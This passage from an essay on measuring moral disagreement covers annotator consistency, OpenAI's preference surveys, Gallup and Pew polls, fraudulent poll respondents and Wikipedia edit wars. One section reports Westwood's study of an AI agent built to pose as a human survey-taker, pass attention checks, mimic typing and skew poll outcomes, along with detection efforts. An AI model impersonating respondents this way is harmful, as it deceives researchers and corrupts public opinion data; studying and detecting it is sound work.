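The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had changed their score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They based this classification partly on the content of the exchange. For example, they classed a changed score for a greeting as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion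 about, and a changed score for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. The figures therefore aren't independent evidence that people have more of an opinion on value questions.

Removing inconsistent annotators has its own risks. In the harmfulness data, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Perhaps the consistent annotators were more careful, but someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also be consistent. Someone who is torn about assisted dying may sincerely give different answers on different days, and removing such people would discard some of the best evidence that the question is hard.

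Repeating a question also can't detect a stable misunderstanding. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, but they will disagree with each other, even though neither was careless and they may share the same values.

**Asking annotators to validate their labels** helps distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. In a method Weber-Genzel and colleagues developed in 2024, annotators give a reason for each label, then judge in a second round whether their own and other people's reasons support the labels. If someone rejects their own earlier reason, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by it, the disagreement is more likely to be real. The method was designed for questions about what a sentence implies, and on a moral question annotators might reject a reason merely because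 they dislike the conclusion. Still, if the minority's reasons make sense to people who chose the other label, that is evidence of real disagreement that label counts alone don't provide.

**Comparing groups of annotators** can reveal disagreement that carelessness is unlikely to explain, such as when religious and secular annotators answer a question differently but each group is fairly united. Xu and Jurgens describe models that estimate a separate answer for each group, and others that let a developer assemble an imaginary jury and predict its votes. They also cite work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics, presumably because they understood it better. Differences between groups can therefore reflect knowledge as well as values.

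Demographic groups often explain little of the disagreement among annotators. According to Xu and Jurgens, moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, and adding annotators' demographics to a model may bring only small improvements. Two Catholic nurses of the same age can have good reasons to disagree about assisted dying, but a model that accounts only for differences between groups would treat their disagreement as noise.

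### Predicting which arguments divide annotators

If a program could predict disagreement from the text alone, a developer could use it on questions no annotator has seen. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried this with 9,324 arguments on controversial topics. Annotators had marked which values each argument appealed to, such as achievement, personal security or concern for others. The researchers used the eight most common values and the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most. They counted an argument as subjective for a value unless all four agreed on whether it appealed to that value.

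One study compared two strategies for predicting disagreement. The indirect strategy predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether they differed. The direct strategy trained a model to predict whether annotators would disagree, without predicting their individual labels. Both were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged arguments that were subjective with the share of subjective arguments that the model found. The best indirect method scored 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. The best direct method, based on the language model Llama, scored 0.80.

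The gap is large, but it is not entirely due to the change of strategy, because the researchers also balanced the training data for the direct methods by adding paraphrases, which they couldn't do for the indirect ones. Even so, 0.80 suggests that an argument's wording helps predict whether these four people would read it differently.

It doesn't follow that the model can recognise contested value questions. In one example, an argument for a multi-party political system says it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with equal opportunities and another with achievement, yet both could support the system. The annotators were asked to interpret the argument, not to judge whether it was right. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement includes noise, and their definition makes this a serious problem. If four people who really agreed each made errors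 at the 15 per cent rate calculated above, they would appear to disagree on nearly half of the items.

### Asking annotators where they stand

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied how people arrive at judgements of fairness. Thirty crowd workers first reflected on how their ethnicity, gender and physical or mental ability had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Finally, they highlighted the passages that mattered to them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained why. The task took 32 minutes on average, and the researchers interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

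The explanations contained information missing from the ratings. The skincare advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that the phrase made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean she was not pretty enough. The first reaction is about the woman's own feelings and is hardly a judgment that the advertisement is fair. A third worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on reflection that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

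The study covered only 30 people and two texts, which the researchers had deliberately loaded with references to gender, so it can't show how often reflection changes a judgement. It does show that some first answers are provisional, which is a reason to be cautious about quick ratings. When asked to reflect, some workers found it painful to recall discrimination, and others wrote almost nothing. Asking for reasons at this depth on every item would also be slow and expensive, so a developer would probably do it only for questions that already appear to divide people.

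### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec with public preferences. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer might be subjective. They ranked the candidate answers, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good answer.

On average, participants agreed with the Model Spec Ranker, the model that applied the Spec, about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

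The 80 per cent figure measures participants' agreement with a model's reading of the rules, so we can infer little from it about how far they agreed with each other. The figure would be the same if participants split 80 to 20 on every comparison and the ranker always matched the majority, or if participants were unanimous every time and the ranker differed from them in a fifth of the comparisons. The questions would have been contested only in the first scenario.

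To deal with the gaps, OpenAI had a reasoning model propose changes to the Spec and test whether they improved agreement with participants. A researcher also read the responses and drafted proposals, which a model checked against participants' written explanations. The researcher sometimes noticed more than the model did, for example that participants would want an AI to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. They also weighed risks such as large-scale manipulation, which participants had little reason to consider because they judged one answer at a time.

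The company concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It took up part of that work in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the participants' criteria for 986 prompts. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including conflicting ones. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

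One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Under the full list of criteria, an answer should clearly object to discrimination on moral grounds, but also keep a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. The core list leaves out both criteria and keeps those about warning of legal risks and challenging the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core list often reflects dominant views. It still predicted the crowd's average ranking of new answers as well as the full list did, matching 76 per cent of comparisons, while the full list matched 75 per cent. That result alone would give a developer no reason to keep the conflicting criteria, but averaging the rankings removes most of the disagreement those criteria record.

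Disagreement about how a chatbot should answer is also different from disagreement about the value question itself. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants generally wanted the model to give arguments for and against. Supporters and opponents of a basic income can easily agree on that, so a developer who saw their similar ratings could wrongly conclude that the policy was uncontested.

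### Why five annotators are not enough

Many projects collect only a few judgements per item. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population holds a minority view and a company draws five annotators at random. Each has a 0.9 chance of belonging to the majority, so the chance that all five do, and that the company misses the minority view entirely, is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

A panel of five can also fail to include anyone from a larger minority. On a question that splits people 70 to 30, the chance of a unanimous panel is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17 per cent. When the split is 60 to 40, most of the panel will hold the less popular view 32 per cent of the time.

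| Annotators | Chance of missing a 10% minority | Chance of unanimity on a 70/30 question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 37% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 17 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 29 | 5% | under 0.01% |

OpenAI's survey had an average of nearly 17 participants for each prompt, which is far better than five, but a group of that size would still include no one from a 10 per cent minority about one time in six. These figures assume that participants are drawn at random. A single dissenter among 17 could also easily be someone who misread the question. Some crowds are larger, such as the Reddit users whose moral verdicts researchers have compared with those of language models, but their members are self-selected.

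A developer can learn more from small panels by combining results from many similar questions. If one annotator in five regularly dissents on questions about the end of life, that pattern is much stronger evidence than any one panel's result. But combining results could hide differences within the subject, such as that most people accept that patients may refuse treatment but disagree more about whether doctors may give them a lethal drug.

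### Who answers, and what they are free to say

Outsiders rarely know who the annotators are. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis that found the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Participants in OpenAI's survey had to be able to read English, which leaves out most people in many countries. Adding annotators from a neglected group doesn't fully solve the problem. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the insight people associate with its experience.

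Instructions can remove disagreement before annotators rate anything. If the guidelines tell annotators to mark any answer that endorses assisted dying as harmful, their agreement shows only that they followed the guidelines. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. Their annotators largely agreed, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Arzberger and colleagues gave their workers a definition of fairness that included equal opportunities and recognition of diverse needs. A worker who thought fairness meant applying the same rule to everyone would have had to set that view aside or ignore the definition.

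Measured disagreement also depends on which answers annotators can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. When developers ask people to choose among model-written answers, the options may be too similar for people to express what they want. For example, if every answer on assisted dying is polite and neutral, an annotator who considers the practice murder can only choose between them on tone.

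The same finding suggests that if annotators had a chatbot answer for them, their answers would probably cluster around a few models' usual positions, and a contested question would look more settled than it is. Repeating the questions might not expose these annotators, since a chatbot can be more consistent than a tired person. The company would then be measuring existing models' default answers and using them to train the next model.

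### Annotators and the three test questions

Asking a large and varied group of annotators about assisted dying itself, and not only about a chatbot's answer, would easily reveal the reasonable disagreement over it. If the annotators gave the same answers a week later and could explain them, carelessness would be an unlikely cause of the disagreement. To find out whether the disagreement was also well informed, the company would have to test what the annotators knew, which ordinary rating tasks don't do.

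A panel of five annotators asked whether slavery should be legal would usually be unanimous simply because it was small. If 2 per cent of people said yes, a panel of five would include none of them 90 per cent of the time, but a panel of 29 would include at least one 44 per cent of the time. Asking the same annotators again would remove many of the answers given by mistake and some of those given as jokes. Anyone who still said yes would be a consistent dissenter, as an abolitionist would have been in 1835, and only their reasons could show whether the view was fringe.

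Recruitment gives some protection against manufactured controversy. A campaign can send a regulator millions of comments under other people's names, but it can't easily add millions of ratings to a dataset when the company selects and pays the annotators, though it can still influence what they believe. Many annotators may also have no opinion on net neutrality until someone asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues changed almost at random between interviews. A split among annotators on net neutrality could therefore come from near-random answers rather than from reasonable or manufactured disagreement, and asking the same people again would be a cheap way to check.

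## Opinion polls

Pollsters can ask people directly about an issue such as assisted dying, rather than about a chatbot's answer on it. If they choose respondents carefully, the results can represent the views of a whole country. But people also answer questions that they have misread, have never thought about or don't take seriously, so some of the disagreement in polls isn't real.

### What a probability sample allows

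For its yearly survey of American values, Gallup (2026) dialled random telephone numbers and interviewed 1,001 adults between 1 and 17 May 2026. Random selection makes it possible to calculate how far the sample's answers are likely to be from the population's. If a share p of all adults hold a view, the share in a random sample of n people will be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. For an even split and 1,001 people, that is 3.1 percentage points. Gallup gives a margin of 4 because it weights the answers to match the population's age, education and so on, which makes the estimate less precise.

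Most people called by pollsters never take part. If their views differ from those of participants of the same age and education, the result will be wrong by an amount that the margin of error doesn't include. With an opt-in sample, the pollster doesn't know anyone's chance of taking part, so the poll's accuracy depends on whether weighting can make the volunteers resemble everyone else.

A good probability sample lets us estimate how a population would have answered one question, in one wording, at one time. It also picks up small minorities. Five randomly chosen annotators would miss a 5 per cent minority 77 per cent of the time, but a poll of 1,001 adults should include about 50 of its members, though it is harder to tell whether they meant what they said.

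### What Americans call morally wrong

Gallup asks people whether they personally believe each of 20 practices is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they think it should be legal. The table compares Gallup (2024) with the 2026 figures in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* and the Miami Herald. The last column shows which party's supporters were more accepting in 2026, and by how many points.

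| Practice | Acceptable, 2024 | Acceptable, 2026 | Party gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 64% | 62% | Democrats, 46 |
| Death penalty | 55% | 52% | Republicans, 43 |
| Abortion | 54% | 49% | Democrats, 55 |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 53% | 49% | Democrats, 24 to 38 |
| Medical testing on animals | 48% | 45% | Republicans, 8 |
| Changing one's gender | 44% | 38% | Democrats, 55 |
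| Extramarital affairs | 11% | 7% | Little difference |

In 2026, 41 per cent called abortion wrong, 45 per cent said the same of doctor-assisted suicide and 48 per cent of animal testing. Gallup polled only about 750 people on each practice, so any one of the changes in the table could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all seven fell. But Gallup also weighted the 2026 results by party identification, which it had not done in 2024, and this may account for some of the change.

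Abortion and animal testing both divide Americans almost evenly, but opinion on abortion differs much more by party. If the country consisted of two equal parties with the gaps in the table, party would account for about 30 per cent of the variance on abortion and less than 1 per cent on animal testing. A developer who looked for contested questions by comparing Democrats with Republicans would find abortion but could easily miss animal testing.

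A moral judgement is also different from a view about the law. In 2024, 53 per cent found doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable, but 66 per cent of those asked thought the law should allow it for patients in severe pain. Some people evidently think others should be free to do what they themselves consider wrong. A model that used the moral figures to judge how contested the legal question was would overstate how evenly divided opinion was.

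The answers a poll offers also affect how contested a question appears. Gallup's interviewers record "not a moral issue" only if the respondent volunteers it, which hardly anyone does. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered it as an option in spring 2025, 29 per cent chose it for assisted dying, while 34 per cent called the practice morally acceptable and 35 per cent called it morally wrong. Normalised contention is 0.88 if the 29 per cent are counted as accepting the practice, which makes the split 63 to 35, but 0.48 if they are counted as conflicting with nobody. Pew adds them to the accepting side, which seems fair, since someone who sees no moral issue in a practice presumably doesn't think it wrong.

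Agreement in a poll can also hide disagreement. According to Gallup (2026), 80 per cent of Americans think the country's moral values are getting worse, including 67 per cent of Republicans and 87 per cent of Democrats. Given their answers on abortion and gender, they can hardly all have the same decline in mind.

### A question that moved

When Gallup first asked in 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones, 27 per cent said yes and 68 per cent said no. Support passed 50 per cent in May 2011 and was 60 per cent in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. It peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and was 65 per cent in May 2026.

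Support for same-sex marriage is 87 per cent among Democrats and 37 per cent among Republicans, although the trend up to 2015 suggested that the question would be nearly settled by now. Overall support has fallen 6 points since 2023, but sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to 5.7 points between two polls with margins of 4, so it would be rash to say that the question is reopening. Normalised contention was 0.73 in 1996 and is 0.83 now, so it has changed little even though the majority has gone from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it.

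### One question in many countries

Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people in early 2025 about nine kinds of behaviour. Religion News Service reports that 96 per cent of Nigerians and 93 per cent of Indonesians called homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 5 per cent of Swedes and Germans. The figure was 39 per cent in the United States and, according to Deseret News (2026), 47 per cent in Israel.

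If everyone else took the opposite view, normalised contention would be 0.15 in Nigeria, 0.19 in Sweden and almost 1 in Israel. Judged by these numbers, the question is settled in Nigeria, settled the other way in Sweden and unsettled in Israel. Views on gambling also vary by country. In Indonesia 89 per cent called it wrong, as did 71 per cent in Italy, while two-thirds of Australians considered it acceptable or not a moral issue.

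The questions differed slightly between countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), Americans could answer "morally wrong", while people elsewhere could answer "morally unacceptable". Interviewers also recorded "depends on the situation" when respondents volunteered it, except in Australia and the United States. These differences might shift a result by a few points, but not from 5 to 96.

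A more serious problem is that people may hide their views from pollsters. Nigerian law punishes same-sex relations with prison, so a Nigerian who sees nothing wrong with them has good reason not to tell a stranger. The true share of Nigerians who disapprove may still be very high, but a poll can't show how many respondents actually disapprove and how many are just being cautious.

An assistant that used local opinion would have to treat the question as settled in both Lagos and Stockholm, but with opposite answers. If it used world opinion, it would treat the question as open in both cities. The poll results don't show which policy is better, or how the assistant should respond to a Nigerian student in Stockholm.

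### Opinions about a law that never existed

In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had a view.

*The Washington Post* repeated the question nationally in 1995. Of those polled, 24 per cent favoured repeal, 19 per cent opposed it and the rest had no opinion. Among those who took a side, normalised contention was 0.99, higher than on almost any real issue. Including the people with no opinion reduces it to 0.18, which is still too high for a law that nobody could have known anything about.

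The people who answered may have done so in good faith. Someone who hears "public affairs" may reasonably guess that the act concerns government and answer from a general trust or distrust of government. That answer reflects a real attitude, but it doesn't show disagreement about the act. Pollsters can reduce this problem by offering "no opinion" as an option or by asking what people know before asking what they think.

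### How wording moves the result

Since 1996 Gallup has regularly split its sample at random to ask about assisted dying in two ways. It asks one half whether the law should allow doctors to "end the patient's life by some painless means" if the patient and family request it. It describes a patient in severe pain to the other half and asks whether doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide".

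| Year | "End the patient's life" | "Commit suicide" |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65% | 68% |
| 2005 | 75% | 58% |
| 2013 | 70% | 51% |
| 2024 | 71% | 66% |

In its report on the 2005 survey, Gallup attributed the gap to the word "suicide", which is probably right. The two versions also describe different acts, since in one the doctor ends the patient's life and in the other the doctor helps patients end their own. But people who distinguish between these acts usually consider killing by the doctor worse, so if the wording had no effect, support for it should have been lower.

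The gap varies. Each half sample in 2024 had a margin of error of 6 points, so a difference of 5 points could be due to chance, but differences of 17 and 19 could not. In 2013 an AI developer could have found either 27 or 45 per cent opposition, depending on which result they read. Either figure is high enough for the question to count as contested, but on a question closer to a threshold, a difference this large would determine whether it did.

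Earlier questions in an interview can also affect answers to later ones. In May 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions about gay rights, and 42 per cent supported it. In March and July that year, without those earlier questions, support was 33 and 32 per cent. The comparison is rough because the polls took place months apart and the wording varied a little.

### Cheering for a party

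Some respondents give an answer they know is false, to show which side they are on. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the political scientist Brian Schaffner and the pollster Samantha Luks showed people two unlabelled photographs of crowds, one from that day and the other from Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which showed more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. Some of those Trump voters probably saw that the crowd was smaller and chose it anyway.

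In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. This suggests that much of the gap came from people who knew the correct answer or were aware that they didn't know it.

Researchers can't pay respondents for correct answers about abortion, because they have no agreed set of correct answers to score against. Partisan cheering may well account for part of the 55-point party gap on abortion, but this method can't measure how much. The share is probably smaller than it is for questions about crowd sizes, since people often choose a party because of their moral views. Pollsters can at least avoid encouraging cheering by leaving politicians' names out of the question.

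### One in five young Americans

The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The article appeared in December, shortly after a congressional hearing on antisemitism at universities. The finding spread quickly on social media and made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

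Researchers at the Pew Research Center were suspicious of a poll that used an opt-in sample and reported a rare attitude among young adults, a combination that had produced large errors before. The poll also found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion, while other organisations' probability samples that year had found between 26 and 28 per cent.

In January 2024, Pew Research Center checked the results by putting five of the questions, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 adults from a panel it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Only 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, the same share as in every other age group. Opposition to abortion among the young was also lower than in the original poll, at 23 per cent.

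Pew attributes this to bogus respondents in opt-in polls, who click through surveys as quickly as possible to collect a reward and tend to answer yes. They also often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because this gets them past screening questions, though Pew is not certain why. In an earlier experiment, Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12 per cent of the supposed under-30s and 24 per cent of those who claimed to be Hispanic said yes.

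The diagnosis is an inference, since Pew did not identify the bogus respondents in YouGov's sample. But it also explains the odd result on abortion, which a sudden change in young people's views between December and January could not plausibly explain. *The Economist* added an editor's note about Pew's findings in March 2024.

In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist Sides (2024) disputed that all opt-in polls are worthless. He argued that they were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election and that YouGov is one of the better firms. Pew accepts that opt-in and probability polls often give similar results when measuring a common attitude among all adults. But anyone checking for fringe dissent needs to know about rare attitudes.

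### Why small minorities are hard to read

A little algebra explains why the same bogus respondents can ruin one result and barely affect another. Suppose a share b of the sample is bogus and says yes with probability y, while a share m of the sincere respondents say yes. The poll will report

(1 − b)m + by.

If 5 per cent of the sample answers at random, so that y is 0.5, a view that nobody holds will appear to have 2.5 per cent support, while a view with 50 per cent support will still show 50 per cent. If the bogus respondents always say yes, these figures become 5 and 52.5 per cent. An error of that size barely affects the result for an evenly divided question, but it can make a view that nobody holds appear to have the support of a small minority.

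For the Holocaust question, if 3 per cent of sincere young adults agreed, at least 17.5 per cent of respondents in the age group would have to be bogus for agreement to reach 20 per cent. Their share of the whole sample could be much smaller. If the under-30 group was a fifth of the sample and all the bogus respondents claimed to be in it, they could make up 20 per cent of the group but only 4 per cent of the sample.

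Even the 3 per cent may be too high. Pew's researchers would not have chosen this wording, because people who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and "is a myth" is ambiguous. They also note that some people may take offence at such a question and answer insincerely. On the other hand, sincere deniers may hide their view or refuse to take part.

Pollsters can check for false answers by including a question to which almost nobody can truthfully say yes, such as whether they have a submarine licence. If 3 per cent say they do, a finding that 3 per cent support slavery is not evidence that anyone supports it. Pollsters can also reverse the statement, so that people who habitually agree are counted on the other side, or ask people who chose the outrageous answer to explain it. Any support that remains after these checks is probably real, though the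 view may still be fringe.

The problem also affects polls on less outrageous subjects, such as churchgoing. In April 2025 the Bible Society reported, based on a YouGov poll, that monthly churchgoing had risen from 8 to 12 per cent of adults in England and Wales since 2018. Fowle gives the reported rise among people aged 18 to 24 as 4 to 16 per cent. The society withdrew the report in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had failed to apply some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and the survey was especially vulnerable to fraud because it needed many young people from particular ethnic groups. NatCen's *No revival in sight* found church attendance still below its level before the pandemic.

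### AI agents that answer surveys

A trick question about submarines catches careless people, but a language model can easily spot it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*) tested an AI agent built to pass as a human respondent. The agent receives a profile with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It can imitate a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

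The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in an invented town. When asked to do something few people can do, such as quote the Constitution exactly, it nearly always declined. Completing a survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

The agent also followed instructions to favour a side without changing its stated party. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such agents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents.

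The same arithmetic applies to a contestedness threshold. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,500 real respondents dissent on a value question, and a company treats a question as open once dissent reaches 10 per cent. Adding 84 agents that all dissent would reach that threshold, at a cost of about $4.20. The attacker would still face the harder task of getting that many accounts into the panel.

AI agents that answer polls might also hide dissent. On a scale that measures people's wish to see society collapse into chaos, Westwood's agent never endorsed two of the statements, probably because the model's safety training discourages such answers. Agents without special instructions could therefore make extreme views look rarer than they are, whereas people who click yes to everything make them look more common.

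Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's device, history and behaviour over many surveys. They have a point, because Westwood's study did not test whether agents could join a commercial panel and stay there. To save time, Westwood also generated most of the answers without entering them into a survey website. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company.

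Prolific has since built a tool to detect AI respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a test Prolific funded, the tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than capable agents. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders test the tool. The figures would also leave out any agent good enough to escape detection.

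Other firms have changed how they run their panels. Verasight's *A simple but crucial strategy for keeping bots and AI fraud out* (2026) recommends limiting how many surveys each member may take, which makes fraud less profitable. Probability panels already have this protection. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy estimates that a fraudster with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but that someone who used AI to answer Pew's would make about $22.

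People may still be the larger problem. *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (Dutwin, 2026) cites an industry presentation claiming that 40 per cent of opt-in interviews in 2025 were probably fraudulent, and that low-paid people working on rows of phones produced most of them. Dutwin runs a competing probability panel, so the figure deserves some caution.

Someone who wants to influence opinion can invent poll results. In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies posted made-up results for three elections, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared one of them as a sign of momentum. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* left the figures out of its database because the firm had not explained how it conducted the polls. An AI system that looks up polls on a value question should at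 least exclude those whose pollsters haven't explained their methods.

### When people misjudge how divided they are

People can also disagree less than they think. In a study published in 2020, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott privately asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 per cent said yes. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and the average guess was 63 per cent.

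The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session and offered every man a service to help his wife find work. Of those who heard the figure, 32 per cent signed up, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Some men had evidently held back because they expected disapproval from people who privately agreed with them.

The sample was small and the men were not typical of the whole country, but the study shows how a question can look contested even when most people agree. People who hold the popular view don't argue for it because they expect opposition, and their silence leads others to expect it too. A language model trained on public statements would learn the same mistake and repeat it to everyone who asked, but a private, well-conducted poll can correct it.

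### Questions that nobody asks

Pollsters mostly ask about matters that are in the news or that a client will pay for. They seldom ask whether slavery should be legal, because everyone assumes they know the answer. But they also skip questions that get little attention, such as the one about a dead parent's diary, so the lack of a poll doesn't show that a question is settled.

Pollsters can also miss a change when they stop asking a question. In Gallup's series on whether doctors may end a patient's life, support was 37 per cent in 1947, 36 per cent in 1950 and 53 per cent in 1973, with no readings between the last two. The majority shifted from against to in favour during that gap, but the series can't show when. Someone relying on the 1950 figure in those years would have treated the matter as more settled than it was.

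Gallup regularly asks about extramarital affairs, and the answers are a useful comparison. In every survey from 2001 to 2024, between 4 and 12 per cent of respondents called affairs morally acceptable. On a question this lopsided, a change of a few points from year to year is not unusual.

### Which kinds of dissent a poll can identify

Polls work best for measuring large, lasting disagreements. Between 2001 and 2024, the share of Americans who found doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable stayed between 45 and 57 per cent. Bogus answers can't explain a split that big in random telephone samples. A single odd wording can't explain it either, since large minorities also appear when the question is worded differently. This is strong evidence that the disagreement is real. Standard polls don't show whether it is reasonable, though some researchers poll people again after they have studied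 and discussed a question.

A poll can set a rough upper limit on fringe dissent. If 3 per cent of a good probability sample said that slavery should be legal, the true share of sincere supporters would probably be lower, but no national poll of ordinary size could measure how much lower. The figure would also contain no information about the supporters' arguments, which matters when courts treat polls as evidence of a society's moral standards.

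A probability sample protects well against cruder forms of manufactured controversy because campaigners can't add people to it. In December 2017, when fake comments made the public look almost evenly divided over net neutrality, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave about 1,000 registered voters arguments for and against the rules, and 83 per cent opposed repeal. A gap that wide between the comments and a proper sample suggests that someone has tampered with the comments. But polls can't be used in this way to detect a campaign that has changed people's opinions.

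## Detecting controversy in texts and online behaviour

A poll covers only the questions somebody has paid to ask. People also argue online unprompted, and their arguments leave records such as deleted sentences, angry articles, and posts that one group shares and another ignores. Controversy detectors use these records to classify a topic or text as controversial. They are cheap, can run every day, and can cover topics no pollster has thought of. But they are an imperfect measure of disagreement about values, because many online fights are about other things and people disagree about many value questions without fighting.

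### Edit wars on Wikipedia

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the site keeps every version. Editors who disagree about a passage sometimes keep restoring their own wording, which Wikipedians call an edit war. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia*, turned these wars into a score, M:

1. Find every revert, meaning an edit that makes the article identical to an earlier version and so undoes somebody's work.
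2. Keep only the pairs of editors who have reverted each other. One-way reverts are often just the removal of vandalism.
3. Give each pair a weight, which is the number of edits to the article by whichever of the two has made fewer.
4. Drop the pair with the largest weight, in case the war is a feud between two people, and add up the other weights.
5. Multiply the sum by E, the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

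The formula is M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ), where Nᵈ and Nʳ are the edit counts of the reverted and the reverting editor.

Suppose that Ana has made 300 edits to an article on assisted dying, Ben 200 and Carla 50, and that all three have reverted one another. The pairs weigh 200 (Ana and Ben), 50 (Ana and Carla) and 50 (Ben and Carla). The weights sum to 100 without the heaviest pair, and multiplying that sum by the number of editors, three, gives an M of 300. The table shows what happens to M when other people join in.

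| Who joins | E | Sum of weights | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| A veteran with 150 edits, who fights Ana and Ben | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| A newcomer with 2 edits, who fights Ana and Ben | 4 | 104 | 416 |
| Ten newcomers with 2 edits each, who fight only Ana | 13 | 120 | 1,560 |

After comparing scores with human judgements, Yasseri and colleagues treated articles with an M above about 1,000 as controversial. The veteran pushes the article above that threshold, but the single newcomer doesn't. M gives newcomers little weight deliberately, because vandals seldom make many edits before an administrator bans them. But this means a hospice nurse who corrects the article twice also counts for almost nothing against someone who has edited it every week for years. Timothy Messer-Kruse, the historian whose correction to the Haymarket article other editors reversed, would have added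 very little to its score. M therefore partly measures standing within Wikipedia, which people earn through time and persistence rather than knowledge.

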